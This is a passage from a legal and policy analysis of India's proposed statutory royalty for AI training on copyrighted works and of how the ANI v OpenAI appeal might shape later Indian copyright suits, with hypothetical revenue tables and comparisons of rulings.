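- a foreign developer earns $10 billion a year from its chatbot, of which $100 million comes from India;
- CRCAT allocates 40% of the royalty to written works;
- owners have registered 200 million written works, which all earn the same amount;
- one news agency has registered 500,000 reports;
- the collecting bodies have no costs.

| | Charged on global revenue | Charged on Indian revenue |
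|---|---|---|
| Royalty | $100 million | $1 million |
| Royalty as a share of Indian revenue | 100% | 1% |
| Share for written works | $40 million | $400,000 |
| Payment for each work | 20 cents | 0.2 cents |
| Payment to the news agency | $100,000 | $1,000 |

If India provides 1% of this developer's revenue, a modest-sounding rate would take everything it earns there. If India's share rose to 5%, the same rate would take 20% of its Indian revenue. The 1% assumption is plausible today, since India accounts for about that proportion of in-app spending on generative AI.

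The agency would still receive very little. Its $100,000 is just over 1% of the $7.5 million ANI asked OpenAI for, although it would collect from other developers too. SpicyIP's *Comments to the DPIIT on their GenAI* similarly predicts that large companies would take most of the money and leave other creators "literal pennies, at best".

The working paper also suggests that the collecting organisations could pay more for valuable works, judging value by measures such as website traffic, licensing, citations and awards. ANI would earn more if licensing counted heavily, because many media companies pay for its reports, and less if traffic did, because people often read those reports on subscribers' sites. The Cyril Shroff Centre doubts that such measures reflect a work's value for training. It also points out that owners would not have to show that any developer had used their works, so people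 could register large amounts of AI-generated text to claim a share.

Global revenue from "the AI system" would be fairly easy to identify for ChatGPT but much harder for Google, whose AI answers are part of its search engine.

### The technology companies' objections

In February 2026 the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade group for technology companies, objected to almost every part of the plan. CCIA's *Response to Working Paper* (2026) likens the royalty to a digital services tax aimed at American companies. CCIA also asks why Indian owners should receive a share of revenue from countries where Indian copyright law does not apply and where local creators may have claims of their own.

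This is CCIA's strongest point. If twenty countries each charged 1% of global revenue, a developer would owe 20% of its revenue before paying for computers or staff. Charging 1% of Indian revenue instead would solve that problem, but it would raise only $1 million from the developer in the example. DPIIT would need a much higher rate to raise a meaningful amount.

CCIA also predicts that developers would exclude Indian works from their training data and avoid building data centres in India. Both predictions depend on what triggers the duty to pay. If copying Indian works or using Indian servers made a developer liable for a share of its global revenue, it would have a good reason to avoid them. But excluding Indian works or keeping servers abroad would save nothing if every company selling in India had to pay the same percentage. A developer with little Indian revenue would instead have a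 reason to leave the Indian market.

CCIA objects to charging for past training because companies made their decisions before the charge existed. It cites *CIT v. Vatika Township* (2014), a Supreme Court tax case. The fairness complaint is reasonable, but the case gives it limited support. The Court presumed that new burdens do not apply retrospectively, and Parliament can override that presumption with clear wording. If it did, CCIA would have to rely on its constitutional arguments about equality and the freedom to do business.

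Takshashila (2026), an Indian think tank, worries more about domestic start-ups, arguing that charging a share of global revenue would penalise companies trying to expand overseas and push them to move. The effect would be small for a start-up that sells only in India, because all its revenue is Indian. A start-up with customers abroad could avoid the charge by moving if the duty to pay depended on where it trained its models, but not if it depended on selling in India.

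India's electronics ministry supports the licence but wants small companies to pay nothing at first. Convergence Now's *Is India About to Make AI Pay for Copyrighted Content?* reports that the ministry suggested a minimum revenue threshold and said the licence could "equitably meet" the aims of supporting technology and protecting creative work.

#### The dissent inside the committee

Nasscom, India's main technology industry association, had a seat on the committee and dissented. It recommended letting developers mine text and data without payment unless the owner opted out, according to Intepat's *AI Training and Copyright in India*. LexisNexis reports that Nasscom also called the royalty a "tax on innovation". CCIA wants a similar exception that would let owners opt out through a robots.txt file.

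The committee replied that small creators could not enforce an opt-out, and this is a serious problem. A novelist may not control the website that carries an extract from her book, and she has no easy way to discover that a crawler ignored her instructions. These difficulties mean an opt-out would not be enough on its own, but they don't justify denying one to owners who could use it.

### Publishers that want to refuse

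A publisher that objects to AI training would lose under the proposal even if it were paid, because it could not demand credit, limit how long a developer kept its works, or license one developer and refuse another. It could only withhold lawful access, for example by adding a paywall. The Cyril Shroff Centre warns that ordinary readers would then lose access too. The Centre suggests combining the licence with an opt-out, because it expects the royalties to persuade many owners to stay in.

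A SpicyIP article, *One Nation, Forced Licenses, Multiple Payments*, makes the more basic criticism that the government has changed its position. In February 2024 the commerce ministry said that existing law was adequate and that developers needed permission for commercial uses outside fair dealing, leaving owners to enforce their own rights. The article also argues that the proposal conflicts with open licences, under which some authors already let people use their works for free.

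Newspapers still want ordinary licensing. *No news content for AI-training without licences* (Hindustan Times, August 2026) warned developers not to use a misreading of the July ruling as a reason to violate copyright. Hindustan Times has an interest in the outcome because its digital arm belongs to one of the trade bodies that supported ANI.

A compulsory royalty could also weaken the market for voluntary deals. CCIA says it would put a "regulatory ceiling" on what Indian publishers can earn. That is likely for training, because few developers would pay more for something the statute already allowed. A ceiling is less likely for live news in chatbot answers, because the working paper deals with training. Publishers could still negotiate over retrieval and sue over answers that copy their wording.

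### How the proposal fits with the July ruling

Bar and Bench presents Justice Bansal's ruling as a departure from the working paper, which did not decide whether present law already permits training as fair dealing. The two are closer on the economics. The judge thought that needing licences from many sources would make model development uneconomic, and the committee also wanted to spare developers thousands of negotiations, so it proposed a single licence with a single payment. The judge's concern is a good argument against requiring separate permission from every publisher, but it barely applies to a royalty that a developer can pay to one body.

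His finding on fair dealing creates a harder legal problem. A developer whose training is already lawful does not need a licence, so it could argue that it owes no royalty. Before the ruling, the Cyril Shroff Centre wrote that Parliament would have to either limit the royalty to training outside fair dealing or impose it even where that defence succeeds. If the July finding stands, the first option might bring in very little money. For OpenAI's obligation to pay not to depend on either legal question, the royalty would have to apply whether or not the training was fair dealing and wherever it took place.

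The proposal's effect on ANI's suit would depend on the rules for past training. A retroactive licence could defeat ANI's claim for damages over training and leave it with a share of the royalties, whichever side had been winning in court. The Cyril Shroff Centre expects that pending suits would lose some or all of their purpose and both owners and developers would challenge the change.

It also points out that a developer that once trained on a pirate library could get a licence for that training by paying the standard royalty, because the working paper would license past training and require lawful access only in future. The paper leaves it to the courts to deal with past access, but the Cyril Shroff Centre argues that judges would have to apply the retroactive licence. If so, Indian book publishers would lose what may be their best claim over past training.

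### Where the proposal stands

The Copyright Act of 1957 still governs AI training because the proposal is not law. DPIIT first gave the public 30 days to comment, then extended the deadline to 6 February 2026, according to CADE's *India extends consultation deadline on generative AI and copyright policy*.

Himani Pande, the DPIIT official who presented the paper, said a second part would follow in about two months, LexisNexis reported. It would cover whether copyright protects works made by AI and who counts as their author. The government was then likely to ask Parliament to amend the Act. Thyagarajan reports in *Copyright Act being reviewed to address challenges posed by generative AI* that Jitin Prasada, a junior commerce minister, told Parliament the government was reviewing whether the Act was adequate for generative AI.

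The committee missed that timetable. On 4 October 2026, ten weeks after the July ruling, Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported that the committee had still not prepared the second paper. If the government keeps to the order Pande described, the amendment has to wait for that paper too.

A publisher therefore cannot safely delay a suit in the hope of royalties, because Parliament may drop the scheme, or just its retroactive part, after the three-year limit on the publisher's older claims has expired.

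## How would each possible ruling shape the Indian cases that follow?

Foreign developers would face a serious risk of liability in India for training only if the Division Bench kept Justice Bansal's finding on territorial reach and overturned his finding on fair dealing. Any other combination would leave most Indian publishers with only claims about chatbots' answers and copies made in India. A narrower ruling is probably the most likely result. The bench could uphold the refusal of an injunction because money would compensate ANI, and leave the question of territorial reach for the trial.

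| Ruling | What a publisher could still claim in India | What a developer would have to change |
|---|---|---|
| Indian law reaches overseas training, and fair dealing protects it (the July position) | Infringing answers, and training on facts that defeat the defence | Little, as long as it keeps its training copies private and uses them only for training |
| Indian law reaches overseas training, and fair dealing does not protect it | Damages for training, as well as infringing answers | Buy licences, or leave out works it would have to fetch from India |
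| Indian law does not reach overseas training, but fair dealing protects training in India | Infringing answers | Almost nothing |
| Indian law does not reach overseas training, and fair dealing does not protect training in India | Infringing answers, and training by developers that copied the works in India | A foreign developer would keep its training copies out of India; an Indian one would need licences |
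| The bench upholds the refusal of an injunction without deciding territorial reach | Everything that ANI claims now, at trial | Nothing yet |

A real judgment may not fit the table neatly. If the court held that Indian law does not reach overseas training, it would not need to rule on fair dealing in OpenAI's case. Indian developers such as Sarvam would then have to wait for another suit to learn whether they owe anything for training in India.

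### Why the bench could leave territory undecided

ANI's case is a commercial suit, and section 13 of the Commercial Courts Act, 2015 allows appeals against only certain interim orders, including the refusal of an injunction. The bench is therefore reviewing Justice Bansal's order, and it has to examine his reasons only as far as needed to decide whether the order should stand.

The Supreme Court set the standard for these appeals in *Wander v. Antox* (1990), a dispute over the brand name of a calcium tablet. A single judge in Madras had refused an injunction, a Division Bench had granted one, and the Supreme Court reversed the Division Bench. It held that an appeal court should not substitute its own discretion unless the first judge acted arbitrarily, capriciously or perversely, or ignored the settled principles on injunctions. If the judge's conclusion was reasonably possible on the material,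 the appeal court should let it stand, even if it would have decided differently. ANI is likewise asking the Delhi bench to grant an injunction that a single judge refused.

Under *Wander*, appeal courts owe less deference to a judge's reading of a statute. Whether a company can make "private use" of a news report is a question of law, so a bench that thinks Justice Bansal misread section 52 can correct him. But his findings on lost business, the adequacy of damages and harm to the public are the kind that appeal courts should respect under *Wander*.

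ANI has to overcome all of these findings to get an injunction, because the bench needs only one sound reason to refuse it. The easiest reason is that damages would be an adequate remedy, since that avoids both difficult copyright questions.

The bench could still leave the finding on territory unreviewed despite OpenAI's November filing. If ANI's appeal fails for another reason, OpenAI will not need to challenge that finding to protect its win. The bench might rule on territory anyway, since later suits will raise the same question, but Indian courts hearing interim appeals often leave difficult questions for trial.

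If the bench upheld the order without mentioning territory, that question would stay open and other publishers could still cite Justice Bansal's reasoning on it. They would have little to cite if the bench expressly left every question open or said that he need not have discussed territory.

The bench could also rely on promises from OpenAI. Srivastava reports that ANI's counsel referred in September to an earlier undertaking by OpenAI. Courts sometimes resolve a request for an injunction by recording a promise from the defendant, for example to keep a website blocked until the trial ends. Such an order would give ANI some protection but would not give other publishers any guidance.

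The bench might hold that Justice Bansal misread the fair dealing provision but still refuse ANI an injunction because damages would be enough. ANI would then lose its appeal but improve its position, and other publishers would have a strong answer to OpenAI's main defence. Alternatively, the bench could send the application back for a single judge to reconsider.

### Which claims would survive if OpenAI won on territory?

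A win for OpenAI would defeat claims over training copies made abroad, but a chatbot may involve other copies. Chowdhary (2026), in *Copyright, Courts, And Code*, contrasts the familiar acts copyright law covers, such as copying and storing, with the technically distinct processes in a large language model. A publisher would have to show that one of those processes involved such an act in India.

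#### Answers that reproduce a work

The claim over answers is the most likely to survive, although OpenAI could try its territorial argument there too. If ChatGPT repeated half of a newspaper column to a reader in Delhi, OpenAI could say that its model generated the answer on an American server, so any reproduction took place in America.

The publisher should therefore rely on its right to communicate the work to the public as well as its right to reproduce it. The Act defines communication as making a work "available for being seen or heard or otherwise enjoyed by the public", including at places and times that people choose individually. It is natural to treat an answer as available where the reader sees it. *SOCAN*, the Canadian case on communicating music to the public, would also help more here than on training.

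OpenAI could reply that it sends each answer to one person, not to the public. It told Justice Bansal that different users receive different answers to the same prompt. That reply would be persuasive if a passage appeared once and nobody could obtain it again, but weak if ordinary users across India could get it by asking. A publisher should therefore repeat its tests from several accounts, on different days, and keep all the results, including those where the passage did not appear.

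A finding against OpenAI would require it to filter answers for readers in India, but not to retrain its models.

#### Copies made during retrieval

A claim over retrieval copies would be less secure. If the developer briefly stores the fetched page on an American server, a ruling that the Act does not cover training copies made in the United States would probably exclude the retrieval copy too. The claim would survive for retrieval on Indian servers, which will become more common as developers handle more requests in India.

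The developer's best defence might then be section 52(1)(c), the exception for transient or incidental storage. ChatGPT often links to its sources, so OpenAI could argue that the copy serves to provide "electronic links, access or integration". A publisher could answer that the chatbot fetched the page mainly to write a summary rather than to provide a link.

The exception does not apply if the owner has expressly prohibited such links or access, so a publisher should state the prohibition on its website before it sues. Indian courts have not settled whether an instruction to crawlers in a robots.txt file is enough. If the publisher sends a written complaint, the developer must stop facilitating access for 21 days. The developer may then resume unless the publisher has obtained a court order, so the publisher should prepare its court application before sending the complaint.

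Justice Bansal's finding on retrieved answers would not help the developer much, because it concerned the wording of those answers, not the temporary copy of the whole report.

#### A model brought into India

Suppose a developer trains a model in Texas and installs it in a data centre in Mumbai. A publisher might argue that the model is an infringing copy of its works and that bringing it into India breaches section 51(b)(iv), the rule against importing infringing copies.

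To succeed, the publisher would have to show that:

1. the model contains a substantial part of a particular work;
2. the model counts as an infringing copy, even though the developer made it abroad;
3. sending computer files to an Indian server counts as importing them.

Training a model abroad may not defeat an Indian copyright claim, because the model could be an infringing copy when it enters India even if training it in Texas was lawful. In *Penguin Books v. India Book Distributors* (1984), the Delhi High Court restrained a distributor from importing American editions of books for which Penguin held the exclusive Indian rights, even though the American publishers had made those editions lawfully.

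OpenAI could point to a 2012 change to section 53. The section once let an official block copies made abroad "which if made in India would infringe copyright", wording that resembles the British test on which Getty relied. Parliament replaced that wording with a procedure for stopping infringing copies at customs. A publisher can reply that the change concerned customs procedure and left the ban on importing infringing copies in place.

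The import argument adds little in any case, because the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the model contains the publisher's work. If it does, installing the model in Mumbai stores that work electronically in India. That is already reproduction on Justice Bansal's reading of section 14, so the publisher does not need the import rule. If the model does not contain the work, the import rule cannot help. A publisher should therefore spend its money on proving memorisation. The import argument also fails against a developer that keeps its model in America and sends only answers to India.

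### What would ANI still have to prove if it won on territory?

The finding on territory makes it easier for Indian publishers to sue, but to win, a publisher must also defeat the fair dealing defence. That requires either getting the July view of the law overturned or proving facts that ANI did not.

Justice Bansal's reasoning about territory depends on access to the works from India, so it may be hard to apply to cases with different facts. The works that might give a publisher the best arguments about fairness often reached developers by another route.

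| Work | Argument that the use was unfair | Link to India |
|---|---|---|
| News report on a free website hosted in India | Weaker, because anyone could read it | Strong, if the developer fetched it from that site |
| Novel in a pirate library hosted abroad | Stronger, because the source was unlawful | Weak, because nobody fetched it from India |
| Article behind a paywall hosted in India | Stronger, if the developer bypassed the paywall | Strong |
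| Song on a foreign video site | Depends on how the developer obtained it | Weak, unless an Indian server supplied it |

An Indian novelist could therefore have better evidence of unfair copying than ANI and still lose because the copying happened outside India. If a developer in California downloaded her novel from a pirate server in Europe, the only connection with India might be the author and her publisher.

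A newspaper that could prove a developer bypassed its paywall would be in a much better position on both points. It would still have to identify the articles and persuade the court that obtaining them this way defeats the defence.

If the Division Bench reversed both Justice Bansal's view of fair dealing and his refusal of an injunction, OpenAI would have to change its conduct before the trial. But the bench would not have found OpenAI liable for damages, and ANI would still have to prove its ownership, the copying and its loss.

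### Which courts would have to follow the ruling?

Justice Bansal's findings do not bind other judges. The Supreme Court said in *State of Assam v. Barak Upatyaka* (2009) that an interim order that does not finally decide an issue is not a precedent, and that the reasons given for it are tentative. Another Delhi judge hearing a textbook publisher's suit could disagree with him about territory, fair dealing or both. That judge would probably still start from the July ruling, because it is long, detailed and, according to LiveLaw, the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright.

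A ruling by the Division Bench would carry more weight, because single judges of the Delhi High Court and the city's lower courts have to follow the law that a Division Bench lays down. On a strict reading of *Barak Upatyaka*, the bench's provisional views would not be binding law either, but Delhi judges do rely on Division Bench decisions about interim orders. Justice Bansal cited one from a patent dispute, *Intex v. Ericsson* (2023), on the use of foreign law in intellectual property cases.

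If the bench held that copying on an American server can never infringe copyright under the Indian Act, single judges in Delhi would almost certainly apply that rule to other foreign developers. A narrower ruling, that ANI had not shown a sufficient connection with India, would let the next publisher try to prove a stronger one.

#### Bombay and Madras

High Courts in other states may follow a Delhi ruling but do not have to. Many likely claimants are based outside Delhi and can sue at home. Much of the Hindi film and music business is in Mumbai, where the Bombay High Court sits, and The Hindu newspaper is based in Chennai, under the Madras High Court.

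Some older decisions in those courts favour copyright owners more on fair dealing. A record label in Mumbai could cite the Bombay High Court's decision against a streaming service in *Tips v. Wynk*, although a developer would distinguish it as Justice Bansal did. A newspaper in Chennai could cite *Blackwood*, where the Madras High Court considered how much was copied, a factor that would count against a developer that saved whole articles.

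If the Delhi High Court accepted OpenAI's territorial argument, a publisher with a choice of courts would have a good reason to sue in Mumbai or Chennai instead. Two High Courts could then apply the Copyright Act differently to the same training run, and developers would have to plan for the less favourable ruling until the Supreme Court settled the conflict.

#### The trial and the Supreme Court

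The trial could change the result even if the Division Bench gives clear answers, because ANI could obtain OpenAI's records and both sides could cross-examine technical witnesses. If this evidence showed even a temporary copy on an Indian server, a ruling about foreign servers would no longer decide the claim.

After winning on territory, OpenAI might try to prevent that inquiry by seeking summary judgment on the training claim. In commercial suits, a court can decide a claim this way, without hearing oral evidence, if the claim has no real prospect of success. OpenAI would have to apply before the court frames the issues for trial. In the July judgment, the court describes the four issues from November 2024 as issues for deciding the injunction application, so it may not yet have framed the issues for trial. ANI's best response would be that only OpenAI knows where the copies went, so the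 court should not dismiss the claim before OpenAI discloses this.

Either side could ask the Supreme Court to hear an appeal from the Division Bench's ruling. Article 136 of the Constitution lets the court choose which appeals to hear, and it is often reluctant to take up interim orders in intellectual property cases. In *Bajaj Auto v. TVS* (2009), a patent dispute over motorcycle engines, it told the High Court hearing the case to finish the trial within months instead of deciding the merits itself. It could do the same in ANI's suit against OpenAI.

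A Supreme Court decision on what the Copyright Act means would bind every court in India. If the court instead refused permission to appeal without giving reasons, it would not be endorsing the Division Bench's reasoning, and under *Kunhayammed v. State of Kerala* (2000) the refusal would not create a precedent. A developer could not accurately cite such a refusal as national approval of overseas training, or a publisher as a defeat for fair dealing.

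### What would happen to other Indian suits?

As of early December 2026, ANI's case seems to be the only Indian copyright suit over language model training that has attracted public attention. A less prominent suit could be pending in a lower court or another High Court.

The closest other dispute concerns personality rights, which protect a celebrity's name, image and voice. In September 2025 the actors Abhishek Bachchan and Aishwarya Rai Bachchan sued Google and others in the Delhi High Court over AI-generated videos. They also objected to a YouTube policy that lets uploaders allow other companies to train AI models on their videos. A ruling on the reach of the Copyright Act would not decide whether the AI-generated videos violate the actors' personality rights, because people in India can watch them wherever the model was trained. But if the court held that the Act does not cover training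 abroad, and a judge applied the same limit to personality rights, the actors' objection to such training could be harder to sustain.

Possible copyright claimants would be affected differently.

| Claimant | If OpenAI wins on territory | If ANI wins on territory and fair dealing | If territory stays undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| News publisher | Would sue over answers | Could also seek damages for reports fetched from Indian sites | Could cite the July finding but would face fair dealing |
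| Book publisher or author | Would need a chatbot that repeats passages | Would gain less if the books came from foreign pirate libraries | Might have to sue before the time limit expires |
| Record label | Could lose its main claim over recordings | Could sue over training on recordings obtained from India | Could try the Bombay High Court |
| Film producer | Would sue over generated clips | Could also sue over training on films obtained from India | Would have to choose a court carefully |

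Record labels could lose the most from a ruling for OpenAI. Copyright in a sound recording covers making another recording that embodies it. A music generator may produce a song that sounds like a famous singer without including any part of a recording. The label might then have no sound recording claim over the output, although it could still sue if it owned the melody or lyrics and the new song copied them. Its stronger claim may be that the developer stored the recording for training, but that claim would fail if the storage took place abroad and Indian law does not apply there.

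Film producers have stronger claims over outputs in Delhi than in Mumbai. In *Star India v. Leo Burnett*, the Bombay High Court held that a film infringes another film's copyright only if it copies the actual footage. A Delhi judge disagreed in *MRF v. Metro Tyres* (2019) and allowed courts to compare the substance of the two films. A video generator that recreates a well-known scene without reusing any frames could therefore infringe copyright in the film on the Delhi view but not on the Bombay view. A Mumbai producer might still sue in Delhi after an unfavourable ruling there on training, because Delhi offers broader protection against such clips.
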